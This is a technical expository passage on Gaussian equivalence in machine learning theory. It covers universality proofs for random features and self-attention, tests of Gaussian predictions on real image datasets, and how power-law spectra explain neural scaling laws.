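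Hu and Lu first follow the training error, defined here as the minimum of the training objective, including the penalty. Adding one sample typically changes the total objective by an amount of order 1, and hence the average by about 1/p. Because there are n swaps and n is proportional to p, changes of this size could add up to an amount that does not vanish as p grows. The proof therefore has to show that a nonlinear sample and its Gaussian replacement have almost the same effect. Leaving out logarithmic factors, Hu and Lu show that each swap changes the expected result by at most p^(−3/2), for a total of at most p^(−1/2). With p = 10,000, these bounds are one millionth per swap and one hundredth overall.

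To compare the two versions of a sample, they fit the model without it. Let s₀ be the score that this leave-one-out fit gives to the missing sample. Adding the sample then raises the minimum of the objective by approximately

min over s of [ℓ(y, s) + (s − s₀)²/(2γ)].

Fitting the new sample moves its score from s₀ to a value s that lowers the loss on that sample, and the second term penalizes disturbing the fit to all the others. γ measures how easily the fit adjusts to the new sample. For the loss ½(y − s)² with γ = 1, the new score is halfway between s₀ and the label. In high dimension, γ is nearly the same for the nonlinear and Gaussian versions, so the two versions can differ only through s₀ and its relation to the label.

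The central limit theorem now applies, because the leave-one-out weights are independent of the missing sample and s₀ is therefore a sum of many small, weakly dependent terms. Hu and Lu show that s₀ and the teacher's signal ξ·x are jointly close to Gaussian. Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues had proved a similar theorem earlier, in *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* (2022). The error bound in Hu and Lu's version grows with the largest output weight, so it is again weak when a few weights are much larger than the rest. Much of the technical work goes into proving that no single weight becomes large at any stage of the swapping.

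The same argument would fail for training scores, which are generally not Gaussian. In simulations with tanh features, logistic loss and 1,800 samples, Hu and Lu found that weakening the penalty made these scores less Gaussian.

Showing that the test errors also match takes another step. For Gaussian features, the test error depends on the variance of the fitted score and its covariance with the teacher's signal. Hu and Lu add a small multiple of each quantity to the training objective. The derivative of the minimum with respect to each coefficient, at zero, equals the corresponding quantity. The swapping argument also applies to these modified objectives, so both quantities agree in the limit. Applying the central limit theorem to a fresh input then gives equal test errors.

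Each assumption of the theorem has a place in this argument:

| Assumption | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|
| Gaussian inputs | Each wᵢ·x is Gaussian, so the formulas for μ₁ and μ* apply |
| Independent Gaussian first-layer weights | The neurons are nearly perpendicular to one another and to the teacher's direction |
| Odd activation | μ₀ and the ρ² term vanish, so the covariance error is of order ρ³ |
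| n, p and d in fixed proportion | The number of swaps is proportional to p, and overlaps are of order 1/√p |
| Convex loss with three derivatives | A quadratic approximation describes the objective near the leave-one-out fit |
| Strongly convex penalty | One sample can move the fit only slightly |
| A minimum that varies smoothly with the two added terms | Their rates of change exist, which only the test error requires |

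Some of these assumptions are made for convenience. Hu and Lu expect the result to hold for activations that are not odd, and say their proof extends easily to many non-Gaussian first-layer weights. The theorem does not cover the hinge loss, because that loss has a corner. This particular method needs strong convexity, because without it a single sample could move the minimiser far away.

### Keeping the weights where the data look Gaussian

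Saeed and Montanari removed the need for convexity by tracking only the minimum value of the training objective. When the objective has several local minima, a small change in the data can make the minimiser jump from one to another while the minimum value hardly moves. They gradually turn all the data from the original matrix X into a Gaussian matrix G through the mixtures sin(t)X + cos(t)G, instead of swapping samples. If the data have zero mean, all these mixtures have the same covariance. They replace the minimum with a smooth average over weight vectors that favours those with low loss, and bound how fast this average can change.

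The theorem restricts the weights rather than the shape of the loss. It uses a domain of Gaussianity, which is the set of weight vectors along which the data look Gaussian. If training searches only within this set and the teacher's weights also lie in it, the minimum training loss has the same limit for the data and the Gaussian surrogate. The data must also have tails no heavier than Gaussian ones, and the loss must satisfy mild growth conditions. The result covers any fixed number of weight vectors trained together.

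For random features, the domain contains the bounded weight vectors whose largest entry shrinks like a power of 1/p. Saeed and Montanari also study *neural tangent features*, which describe a two-layer network whose first-layer weights move only slightly from their random starting values. Each of m neurons contributes d features, so with d = m = 100 there are 10,000 features, all computed from 100 inputs. The resulting feature vectors lie on a thin curved surface, whereas Gaussian vectors spread through the whole space. The errors can still match, but not for every choice of weights, because the score is not Gaussian if all the trained weight is on one neuron.

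The theorem for neural tangent features requires an activation with no linear or quadratic component, which excludes tanh. The evidence for tanh is a simulation with 200 samples in 30 dimensions, in which the training and test errors agreed closely with those of the Gaussian model even though the loss was not convex.

Ordinary training does not restrict the weights to a domain of Gaussianity. To apply the theorem, one therefore has to show that the unrestricted minimiser lies in the domain anyway, which is difficult because the minimiser is hard to describe. One can inspect the fitted weights after a simulation, but showing in advance that they will satisfy the condition requires a separate proof for each class of problems.

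Saeed and Montanari (revised June 2026) give such proofs in two settings. One is a model trained without a penalty, where the ratio of features to samples is fixed and greater than one. Infinitely many weight vectors then give the same training scores, and if one minimiser has bounded length, another has only small entries. The training loss therefore goes to zero on the data exactly when it does on the surrogate. This result covers a network with two hidden layers in which the first layer is random, the output weights are fixed, and only the weights in between are trained.

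The other setting has independent input coordinates and a penalty that acts on each weight separately. If the Gaussian problem has a minimiser with spread-out weights, the minimum loss on the original data is no higher than on the Gaussian data. Universality can therefore fail only if the learner reaches a *lower* loss on the original data by putting large weights on a few non-Gaussian coordinates, as the coin-flip learner did with its single coin. To rule this out, it is enough to study a problem in which a vanishing fraction of the coordinates keep their original distribution and the rest are Gaussian. The paper outlines how to do this for regression with a convex loss and a ridge penalty.

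Universality of the test error is harder to prove without convexity. When a model can fit the training data almost perfectly in many ways, the theorem shows that the lowest and highest test errors among those fits are the same for the original and the Gaussian data, under regularity conditions on the Gaussian model. It does not cover the particular fit that gradient descent selects.

### Other data, more layers and more samples

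Theorists have since extended the equivalence in several directions, though in most of them training still adjusts only a linear readout on fixed features.

Goldt and colleagues replace Gaussian inputs with the output of a generative model, a network that turns random numbers into artificial data such as images. They prove conditions for the equivalence when the generator has a single layer, and support it with experiments for deep, pre-trained generators. One application is a two-layer network in which one-pass stochastic gradient descent also trains the hidden layer. The Gaussian model captures the training and test errors. One-pass training uses each sample once, so the current weights are always independent of the next sample. This removes the dependence that Hu and Lu had to handle with leave-one-out fits. The result does not establish whether the equivalence holds when a network reuses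 its data to learn features.

Schröder, Cui and colleagues (2023) study deep networks in *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning*. All the hidden layers have random, frozen Gaussian weights, and training adjusts only the readout. They prove that the test error of ridge regression is universal when the target is itself a random network with the same hidden layers as the learner. They conjecture the same for other targets and general convex losses, with extensive numerical support.

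In terms of covariances, each layer again acts as a linear map plus new noise, and the noise accumulates. For ReLU layers shifted to have zero mean, 73 per cent of the variance remains linear signal after each layer, so after three layers only 39 per cent is still linear in the input. Schröder and colleagues interpret the accumulated noise as a form of regularisation that comes with depth.

*Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (Dandi, Stephan and colleagues, 2023) studies the surrogate with one Gaussian for each class. Its main assumption is a central limit theorem within each class, meaning that the scores are approximately Gaussian along every weight vector that training may choose. The label can depend directly on the class, whereas in the earlier theorems it had to come from a projection of the inputs or features. Training again adjusts only the weights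 on fixed features. The training error is universal, as is the test error under further conditions. The results also cover weights sampled at random with a preference for low loss, as in Bayesian methods, and several models trained on the same data.

Dandi and colleagues trained a generator on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, passed its output through 1,176 random tanh neurons, and fitted logistic and ridge regression to separate odd from even classes. Data drawn from a mixture of ten Gaussians gave training and test errors that matched those on the generated images. Because the generator was itself fed with Gaussian noise, the agreement is weaker evidence about photographs than a test on real photographs would be.

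Most of these results keep the number of samples proportional to the number of features. *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (Misiakiewicz and Saeed, 2024) drops that restriction for squared loss. Its formula for the test error is the ridge learning curve derived earlier, with the same equation for κ, but the paper replaces the Gaussian assumption in that derivation with a theorem that gives explicit error bounds at finite n. The theory covers both training and test error when the kernel's features are fixed and training finds the linear weights on them.

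Earlier proofs by Cheng and Montanari required quadratic functions of the features to stay close to their averages, and the targets to be very smooth. Most nonlinear kernels on the sphere fail the first condition, because their high-degree features are polynomials with heavy tails. Misiakiewicz and Saeed split the features into two groups. The leading features are low-degree polynomials, whose tails can be controlled. The rest need not look Gaussian individually, because together they add nearly a constant multiple of the identity to the matrix of similarities between samples, which again acts as a ridge penalty.

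They verify their conditions for several cases, including kernels on the sphere that depend only on the angle between inputs. The formula also closely matched simulations on MNIST for up to 20,000 images, but this agreement is empirical. Misiakiewicz notes that such conditions are hard to check in practice because the eigenfunctions of a kernel on real data rarely have an explicit form.

### Attention before training

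A transformer, the architecture behind language models, uses self-attention to combine information from different positions, or tokens, in a text. For each token, the layer computes a score for every token and turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. The weight of token j for token i is proportional to exp(βSᵢⱼ), where S is the matrix of scores and a larger β concentrates the weight on fewer tokens. Dividing each row by its sum makes every weight depend on all the scores in that row, so the argument for ordinary neurons, which act separately, does not apply directly.

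Hayase, Collins and Karakida (2026) proved an equivalence for one attention matrix with random weights in *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention*. In high dimension, the row sums are so nearly constant that dividing by them has little effect. This leaves an exponential applied to each score, with the familiar coefficients of β for the linear part and √(e^(β²) − 1 − β²) for the noise. At β = 1 the linear part accounts for 58 per cent of the variance, and above β ≈ 1.12 the noise is larger.

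The layers in this result are untrained, and the universal quantity is a distribution rather than an error. It is the distribution of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches different directions. The largest singular value tends to 1 and corresponds to plain averaging over all tokens. Nearly all the others are of order 1/√d, and their distribution matches that of the linear part plus noise. This corrects an earlier model that treated the entries before normalisation as independent and so predicted too narrow a spread.

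The theorem assumes mutually perpendicular tokens of equal length and a fixed β. It does not rule out a few outlying singular values, and some appeared in simulations with d = 1,000. Hayase and colleagues expect the equivalence to break down when β grows like the square root of the logarithm of the text's length.

A spectrum alone does not determine how well a model learns. Schröder and colleagues make this point for ridge regression, where the test error also depends on how the target aligns with the eigenvectors. The single-head theorem therefore applies to an untrained layer and does not yet imply anything about a trained transformer.

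Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *Gaussian Equivalence for Multi-Head Self-Attention*, extend the result to a full layer, which has several attention matrices, or heads, in parallel and the projections that follow them. The spectrum of the layer's output is universal after the part common to all tokens is subtracted. They compared the eigenvalues of the softmax layer with those of its Gaussian counterpart, using random weights and perpendicular inputs and taking only the dimensions from seven published models, including BERT-base and GPT-3. The average differences were between 0.24 and 2.82 per cent.

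They also train a linear readout on the layer's frozen output, as a step towards learning. The spectrum is then enough to predict the training loss over time and the error in the recovered coefficients, because the targets in the calculation have no preferred alignment with the layer's random features. Neither quantity is the test error on new text.

When Hayase and Karakida hold the number of parameters fixed and add heads, the predicted coefficient error peaks twice, once where the combined width of the heads' value projections equals the number of tokens and once where the output width equals the number of tokens. Small eigenvalues amplify the noise near both points, as they do at the double-descent peak of linear regression.

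## How well do Gaussian predictions match real datasets?

Nobody can verify the assumptions of the equivalence theorems for photographs or the features of a trained network, so only experiments can show whether the Gaussian formulas work there. In most of these experiments, researchers freeze the features, measure their covariance and their relation to the labels on a large real dataset, and solve the Gaussian equations using those measurements. They then compare the predicted errors with the errors of a model trained on the real features.

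### Squared error on digits and clothes

Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021) designed a Gaussian model for this purpose in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*. Each sample consists of two correlated Gaussian vectors, u and v. The teacher computes the label from u, and the student trains on v. In an application, v stands for the student's features and u for whatever determines the true label. Under regularity conditions, the paper proves formulas for the training and test errors with any convex loss and penalty.

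For real images, u is unknown. This does not matter with squared loss and a linear teacher, because the formulas depend on u only through the averages of y² and yv, which can be computed from the dataset. Every linear teacher that reproduces the labels exactly therefore gives the same prediction.

Loureiro and colleagues measured these averages and the covariance of v on all 70,000 images of MNIST. They then ran ridge regression on subsets of up to 5,000 images to separate odd digits from even ones. The features they tried were the raw pixels, 1,953 random features, a fixed cascade of wavelet filters called the scattering transform, and the kernel that the random features approach as their number grows. In each case, the theoretical curves for training and test error passed through the simulated points, and the theory correctly predicted the location of the double-descent peak.

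They also trained a three-layer ReLU network on all of Fashion-MNIST to separate clothes worn above the waist from clothes worn below it. They then removed the output layer and fitted ridge regression to the remaining 2,352 features at four stages of training. The theory matched the measured errors at every stage. The rank of the features' covariance matrix fell from full at the start of training to 380 after 200 passes through the data. The error peaks where the number of samples equals this rank, so the peak moved as the rank fell.

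These predictions use the features and labels of 70,000 images to calculate how well a learner would do with 1,000 of them, so they are not forecasts from small samples. The experiment tests whether a few averages are enough to determine the whole learning curve, without adjusting any parameters. The match got worse as the training set approached the size of the full dataset. In the Gaussian model, a student with enough data recovers the teacher exactly and its error falls to zero, but on real images some error remains.

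### Why misclassification is harder to predict

When Loureiro and colleagues kept the Fashion-MNIST setup but counted misclassified images instead of averaging squared errors, the Gaussian prediction was clearly wrong. Squared error is unusually easy to predict with a Gaussian model because the ridge weights depend on the training data only through sample covariances, which behave collectively in much the same way for a broad class of distributions. The squared test error of those weights also depends only on covariances. The misclassification rate, however, depends on the whole distribution of the scores.

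A correct prediction of the average squared error gives no information about which images the model will misclassify. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1 and the average squared error is 0.36. If every score is off by 0.6 in the direction of zero, the model classifies every image correctly. The average is the same if the scores are exact for 91 per cent of the images and off by 2 in the direction of the opposite label for the other 9 per cent, but the model then misclassifies that 9 per cent.

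The predictions also failed with a different training loss. Loureiro and colleagues used logistic regression to separate animals from other objects in grey-scale CIFAR-10 photographs, and the measured learning curve disagreed with the theory. With 2,048 training images, the distribution of the scores also differed from the prediction, especially in the tails. The theory did fit a parallel experiment on artificial images that resembled CIFAR-10, but a neural network had labelled those images, so the comparison does not isolate the images as the cause of the failure. In classification, many different teachers can reproduce the same real labels, and the paper leaves open whether another teacher would have given a better prediction.

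### Images made from Gaussian noise

The artificial images came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of Gaussian random numbers into a picture. Seddik, Louart and colleagues (2020), in *Random Matrix Theory Proves that Deep Learning Representations of GAN-data Behave as ...*, give a reason why such images suit Gaussian theory. Each layer of the generator, and of an image-recognition network that processes its pictures, can stretch the distance between two inputs only by a bounded factor. The recognition network's features are therefore a function of Gaussian noise with bounded stretch. This gives them a property called concentration, which means that any single quantity that varies smoothly with the features stays near its average, with fluctuations that do not grow with the dimension. The argument requires the total stretch to stay bounded as the networks grow,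 which GAN designers encourage by limiting the largest singular value of each weight matrix.

Seddik and colleagues studied the Gram matrix, which contains the inner products between all pairs of samples. They proved that, for data drawn from a mixture of concentrated vectors, the leading behaviour of this matrix in high dimension depends only on the mean and covariance of each class. A Gaussian mixture with the same means and covariances therefore gives a Gram matrix with nearly the same spectrum and dominant eigenvectors.

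To test this, they generated 1,500 images of mushrooms, pizzas and hamburgers with the BigGAN model and computed features with three standard networks, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and DenseNet-201. For each network, the eigenvalues and the two leading eigenvectors matched those of the Gaussian mixture. Real photographs of the same three classes also matched, although the theorem does not apply to them. However, the evidence consists of overlaid plots and includes no test error. The theorem covers simple functions of the Gram matrix, such as those that determine the performance of least-squares classifiers and spectral clustering, but it does not by itself give the error of logistic regression.

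Loureiro and colleagues measured classification error on generated images. Their GAN turned 100 random numbers into a colour picture in the style of CIFAR-10, and a network with about 75 per cent accuracy on the real dataset supplied the labels. They trained another network on the generated pictures, froze its hidden layers at four stages of training, and fitted logistic regression to the features. The Gaussian predictions agreed closely with both the training loss and the misclassification rate. They also matched the unexpected result that untrained features gave a lower error than features from early in training. Gaussian predictions can therefore be accurate for learned features and a loss other than squared error, at least when the inputs are smooth functions of Gaussian noise, but nobody knows whether real photographs can be described that way.

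### Real images with random labels

Random labels make real datasets much easier to match with a Gaussian model because they remove the relation between image and class. With such labels, Gerace and colleagues found close agreement between the training loss on real images and Gaussian predictions, for both squared loss and hinge loss. They passed MNIST and grey-scale CIFAR-10 through random features and Fashion-MNIST through the scattering transform, then measured the covariance of the resulting features. Each dataset followed the curve predicted for Gaussian inputs with its own covariance when the regularisation penalty was noticeable, but all three fell on the curve for isotropic Gaussian inputs when there was almost no penalty.

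For squared loss without a penalty, the agreement has to hold and so says nothing about Gaussianity. With n samples and p linearly independent features, where p is less than n, least squares removes the part of the label vector that lies in a p-dimensional space. On average, random labels have a fraction p/n of their squared length in that space, whatever the features are. If the loss on each sample is ½(y − s)², where s is the score, the remaining training loss is

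½(1 − p/n).

With twice as many samples as features, it is 0.25 for digits, photographs and noise alike.

The hinge loss has no such identity, so the agreement there is more informative. Gerace and colleagues explain part of this agreement with a theorem about Gaussian mixtures. If the labels are random and the loss treats the two labels symmetrically, the class means do not affect the limiting training loss. A mixture whose classes share one covariance matrix then gives the same loss as a single Gaussian.

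Real classes do not share a covariance matrix exactly. To see how much this matters, Gerace and colleagues built a mixture of two Gaussians in 900 dimensions, with one class having a variance of 0.98 along directions where the other had 0.01. The training loss differed only slightly from that of a single Gaussian. They also observed that the classes in the real datasets had fairly similar covariances after the feature maps, which helps explain why no gap was visible there.

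### Kernels taken from trained networks

*More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022) used larger networks and represented each image by the derivatives of a network's output with respect to all its weights. Regression with the kernel defined by these features, the *empirical neural tangent kernel*, approximates what small adjustments to the weights could achieve. With a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet, this regression misclassified 19.0 per cent of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 15.9 per cent for full retraining of the network and 33.9 per cent for regression on the last layer alone.

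These features have as many dimensions as the network has weights, far more than there are images. The sample covariance is then a poor estimate of the true one, and inserting it into the learning-curve formula gives unreliable results. Wei and colleagues used generalised cross-validation instead, which needs only the training set and estimates the test error as

training error ÷ [average over i of δ/(δ + nλ̂ᵢ)]²,

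where δ is the ridge and the λ̂ᵢ are the n eigenvalues of the sample covariance. If half of the nλ̂ᵢ are far above δ and half far below, the average is about one half, and the predicted test error is four times the training error.

The experiments covered five image datasets and four sizes of network, with many combinations of sample size and penalty. More than 90 per cent of the predictions were within 0.09 of the measured squared error, in both absolute and relative terms. The larger deviations occurred with weak penalties. Wei and colleagues also computed how strongly each of three estimates correlated with the measured test error:

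| Dataset and network | Cross-validation formula | Spectrum only | Size of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, untrained ResNet-18 | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-18 | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained ResNet-34 | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 |
| Flowers-102, pretrained ResNet-50 | 0.999 | 0.665 | −0.786 |
| Food-101, pretrained ResNet-101 | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 |

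The spectrum-only estimate, which assumes that the target has no preferred direction, did worse even though Wei and colleagues fitted its signal and noise levels to the measured test errors. The last column represents a common type of generalisation bound that grows with the length of the weight vector divided by √n. Its correlation is negative because this quantity tends to rise with more data, while the error falls.

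Wei and colleagues proved that the cross-validation estimate is accurate whenever the sample covariance obeys a certain law from random matrix theory. Gaussian features satisfy this law, and so do linear mixtures of other independent variables. The law probably holds much more widely, but nobody can check it directly on real data because it involves the unknown true covariance. So the agreement is evidence for the law, but it doesn't show that a ResNet's features are Gaussian.

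The same theory explains how pretraining can help without compressing images into fewer dimensions, contrary to a common intuition. On CIFAR-100, the eigenvalues of the pretrained kernel fell off more slowly than those of the untrained one, so its effective dimension was higher. Based on the eigenvalues alone, pretraining should have slowed learning, but the target also lay much more in the pretrained kernel's leading directions, and this effect was stronger. From estimates of both effects, Wei and colleagues predicted that the error would fall as n^(−0.128) with pretraining and n^(−0.016) without. The measured exponents were −0.124 and −0.014.

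### From pixel covariances to learning curves

All these predictions require computing the features first. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (ICLR 2026) removes that step for a large class of kernels. The learning-curve formula for kernel regression requires the kernel's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions. The eigenfunctions are uncorrelated functions of the input that take the place of the covariance eigenvectors. The paper approximates the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions from the covariance of the raw pixels.

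It considers rotation-invariant kernels, whose value for two inputs depends only on their lengths and their inner product. These include the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), the Laplace kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖/σ), and the kernels of infinitely wide, fully connected networks. When all inputs have about the same length, such a kernel is approximately a power series in the inner product,

K(x, x′) ≈ Σ (c_ℓ/ℓ!) (x·x′)^ℓ, summed over ℓ = 0, 1, 2, …

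Let γᵢ be the variance of the data along principal component i, and zᵢ the coordinate along it, rescaled to variance 1. The *Hermite eigenstructure ansatz* is an educated guess about the form of the solution. It states that every eigenfunction is approximately a product of Hermite polynomials in the zᵢ. These are the polynomials z, (z² − 1)/√2, (z³ − 3z)/√6 and so on, which are uncorrelated with one another when z is a standard Gaussian variable. A product with degree αᵢ in each zᵢ has eigenvalue

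c_ℓ · γ₁^α₁ · γ₂^α₂ · …, where ℓ = α₁ + α₂ + … is the total degree.

The kernel affects the eigenvalues only through the coefficients c_ℓ. For a Gaussian kernel of width σ = 4, c_ℓ is proportional to 1/16^ℓ. Suppose the first principal component has variance 1 and the fiftieth has variance 0.001. Up to a common factor, the eigenvalue is 0.0625 for z₁, 0.0039 for the quadratic polynomial in z₁, 0.00024 for the cubic one, and 0.00006 for z₅₀. Kernel regression learns functions with larger eigenvalues from fewer samples, so it learns the cubic function of the first component before the linear function of the fiftieth. In *Rundown of "Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from only Raw Data Statistics"*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) note that even a sixth-degree function can come before a linear one.

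The one-dimensional case shows why Hermite polynomials appear. A wide Gaussian kernel is nearly equivalent to the features 1, x/σ, x²/(√2σ²) and so on, each much smaller than the one before. The leading eigenfunction is therefore almost constant, and the next is almost linear. The third has to be uncorrelated with the constant, and removing the overlap turns x² into x² − γ, a rescaled Hermite polynomial. This step uses the Gaussian assumption. If x were uniform on an interval, the same procedure would produce Legendre polynomials instead.

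*Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* proves the ansatz for Gaussian data in two limits: for the Gaussian kernel as its width goes to infinity, and for any power-series kernel as the ratio of each coefficient to the one before goes to zero. Neither theorem covers the Laplace kernel or the kernels of ReLU networks. For those, the coefficients eventually grow so fast that the predicted eigenvalues increase without limit, so the paper cuts off the series, usually at a degree between 5 and 10. This worked well in the experiments, but the paper doesn't prove that it should.

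A learning curve also depends on how the target divides among the eigenfunctions. To measure this, the team evaluated 30,000 Hermite polynomials on 80,000 labelled images. These polynomials are slightly correlated on real images, and a simpler fitting method attributed too much of the target to the overlapping ones. The team therefore removed the overlaps one polynomial at a time, starting with the lowest degrees. Like Loureiro and colleagues, they used a measurement on many images to predict learning from fewer. But their measurement does not involve the kernel, so a single decomposition of the target works for every kernel.

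The ansatz treats the pixels as Gaussian, and the learning-curve formula also treats the kernel's eigenfunctions as independent Gaussian variables. The second assumption is false even for Gaussian pixels, since the eigenfunction z₁² − 1 is a function of another eigenfunction, z₁. Still, the predicted curves closely followed the measured squared error on several real tasks, such as separating vehicles from animals in CIFAR-5m and even from odd house numbers in SVHN. For polynomial targets on ImageNet images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, the theory also gave how many samples a Laplace kernel needs to reduce the error to 0.5, including the constant factor.

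CIFAR-5m is weaker evidence than real photographs would be, because its more than five million images came from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10, and Loureiro and colleagues had already found generated images easier to predict than photographs. SVHN and ImageNet contain real photographs, but for the Laplace and ReLU-network kernels, the team first made the images more suitable by partly evening out the variances and scaling every image to the same length. Without the scaling, the Laplace predictions for real labels no longer agreed with experiment.

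### When are images "Gaussian enough"?

The ansatz failed in three kinds of test, one of which used a kernel that was too narrow. On Gaussian data with a largest variance of about 0.83, the predicted eigenvalues became inaccurate once the kernel width σ fell to about 1, because high-degree polynomials were no longer much smaller than low-degree ones.

The predictions also failed on data with too few important directions. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* counts these directions with the effective dimension, (Σγᵢ)²/Σγᵢ², where γᵢ is the variance along direction i. It equals d when d directions have equal variance and is close to 1 when a single direction dominates. Inputs have nearly equal lengths only when the effective dimension is large. Predictions for the Laplace kernel needed an effective dimension of about 20, whereas those for the smoother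 Gaussian kernel worked on unprocessed CIFAR-5m images, where it is about 9.

The remaining failure was that the predictions became less accurate from CIFAR-10 through SVHN and MNIST to the mushroom table. Histograms of the first few principal components also look less bell-shaped in that order. The predictions therefore worked better for more complicated images. The paper does not define "Gaussian enough" numerically, so the only way to find out whether a new dataset qualifies is to test it.

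The ansatz gives poor predictions for MNIST, but Loureiro and colleagues accurately predicted ridge regression curves for the same dataset. They measured the covariance of the nonlinear features on the actual images, whereas the ansatz involves calculating it from the pixels as if they were Gaussian, which is a much stronger assumption.

### The order in which networks learn polynomials

The eigenvalues also predicted how training time varies across target functions in networks that learn their own features. Karkada and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two wide hidden layers, each on a single Hermite polynomial of either Gaussian data or CIFAR-5m images. They used fresh samples at every step and counted the steps until the squared error fell to 0.1. The number of steps was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the eigenvalue that the ansatz assigns to the polynomial under the corresponding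 infinite-width kernel. A polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller took about 10 times as many steps.

If the hidden layers hardly change during training, kernel theory gives a time proportional to 1/λ, so the same polynomial would take 100 times as long. The team confirmed this by rescaling the network's output to suppress feature learning. With feature learning, the exponent stayed at one half when they changed the depth, width, learning rate, batch size and data covariance, but it fell to about 0.4 when they pushed feature learning to an extreme. In December 2025 they were still looking for an explanation of the exponent of one half. Each network was trained on only one polynomial, so the experiment does not show whether a network would follow the same order on a target that combines many of them, as real labels do.

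## What do Gaussian models explain about neural scaling laws?

Within a family of architectures, the test loss of large neural networks falls as a power of the amount of training data, the number of parameters and the amount of computation. Researchers call these regularities *neural scaling laws*, and AI companies use them to decide how large a model to train. For language models, Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022 a formula of the form

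L = E + A·N^(−a) + B·T^(−b),

where N is the number of parameters, T is the number of training tokens, and E is the entropy of the text, below which no model can go. Atanasov and colleagues note that in an earlier study, by Kaplan and colleagues, the exponents for language were below about 0.1. With an exponent of 0.1, halving the loss takes 1,024 times as much data.

The Gaussian model accounts for both the power law and the value of its exponent, provided that the eigenvalues of the data covariance and the coefficients of the target themselves follow power laws.

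### The exponent for data

Suppose the i-th eigenvalue λᵢ is i^(−α) and the squared target coefficient vᵢ² is i^(−β), with α and β both greater than 1. The labels have no noise, and the fit uses no ridge. In the ridge learning curve derived earlier, the learnabilities λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) then add up to the number of samples n. Treating the sum as an integral gives

κ^(−1/α) · (π/α)/sin(π/α) ≈ n,

so κ falls as n^(−α). The soft threshold lies at the mode whose eigenvalue equals κ, and the number of that mode is proportional to n. For α = 1.5 and 1,000 samples it is mode 414. The learner recovers about 97 per cent of the coefficient of mode 41, half that of mode 414, and 3 per cent that of mode 4,140. With 10,000 samples, the threshold moves to mode 4,140.

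As n grows, the overfitting factor in the learning curve tends to the constant α (1.5 here), so it does not affect the exponent.

The rest of the error is signal that the fit fails to recover, Σ (1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ². Modes beyond the threshold are almost entirely missing, and their total contribution falls as n^(−(β−1)). Modes before the threshold are nearly learned, but slight shrinkage leaves an error of about (κ/λᵢ)²vᵢ² in each. For the first mode this falls as κ², or n^(−2α). The slower of the two rates determines the result:

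E ∝ n^(−min(β−1, 2α)).

With α = 1.5 and β = 1.4, the exponent is 0.4, so ten times the data divides the error by about 2.5, and halving the error takes 5.7 times the data. The 2α limit matters only for targets concentrated in the leading modes. With β = 6, the exponent is 3 instead of 5 because the error remaining in the first few modes is larger than the error from all the modes beyond the threshold.

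For most targets, the exponent is β − 1 and does not depend directly on how fast the eigenvalues fall. The eigenvalues determine the order in which the learner learns the modes, and β describes how much of the target remains to be learned at each point in that order. If the target weights have no preferred direction, β equals α, so the exponent is α − 1.

Label noise and regularisation change the scaling law. Without a ridge, label noise of variance σ² adds an excess error that levels off at (α − 1)σ², so the power law eventually stops. A fixed ridge δ prevents κ from falling faster than δ/n, which in the noiseless example eventually lowers the exponent from 0.4 to 0.4/1.5, or about 0.27. Atanasov and colleagues confirmed the formulas in simulations on 10,000-dimensional Gaussian data with power-law spectra.

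This derivation derives one power law from another, so it explains neural scaling laws only to the extent that real data have the assumed structure. The covariances of many real datasets follow power laws, but the target coefficients matter just as much, and they depend on the labels and the kernel as well as the inputs.

### Too little data or too few parameters

Ridge regression has one weight per feature, so the calculation so far says nothing about model size. Atanasov and colleagues add it with *linear random features*. The inputs are Gaussian vectors in D dimensions with covariance Σ. A fixed random matrix F compresses each input to N numbers, and training fits one weight to each of them:

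f(x) = xᵀFθ.

Taken literally, this network can learn only linear functions. But Atanasov and colleagues follow Maloney and colleagues in treating the D coordinates as the nonlinear features of an infinitely wide network, with D much larger than n and N. The N compressed features then represent a network with N parameters whose hidden layers barely change during training.

Without a ridge, the counting rule becomes

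Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) = min(n, N),

so the scarcer resource sets the threshold. A thousand samples cannot teach many more than the first thousand modes, however large the model, and a thousand random features cannot represent many more than that, however much data there is.

When parameters are the bottleneck, the error is proportional to

N^(−min(β−1, α)) / (1 − N/n).

In the running example, increasing the data from 2,000 to 10,000 samples cuts the error of a 1,000-parameter model by 44 per cent. Unlimited data would then remove only another 10 per cent. But if data are plentiful, making the model ten times larger divides the error by 2.5. Atanasov and colleagues describe these two kinds of improvement using terms introduced in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021). Increasing the resource that limits performance gives *resolution-limited* scaling, with an exponent that depends on the data and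 the target. Increasing the other resource gives *variance-limited* scaling, in which the error approaches a floor and the gap above that floor typically shrinks with an exponent of 1.

The limit is α for parameters and 2α for data because limited features and limited data affect the error in a nearly learned mode differently. Limited data shrinks the fitted coefficient by a fraction of about κ/λᵢ, so the squared error scales with (κ/λᵢ)². With limited features, the model cannot represent a fraction κ/λᵢ of the mode's variance, so the squared error scales with κ/λᵢ itself.

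A model can also be too small even when it has far more parameters than samples. This happens when β is greater than α + 1. With α = 1.5 and β = 3.5, the error at first falls as n^(−2.5), but the random choice of features adds a variance that falls only as n^(−0.5)/N. The variance overtakes the first term when n is about √N, so the error of a model with a million parameters starts to fall more slowly at around 1,000 samples. Averaging several models with independently drawn features removes this variance.

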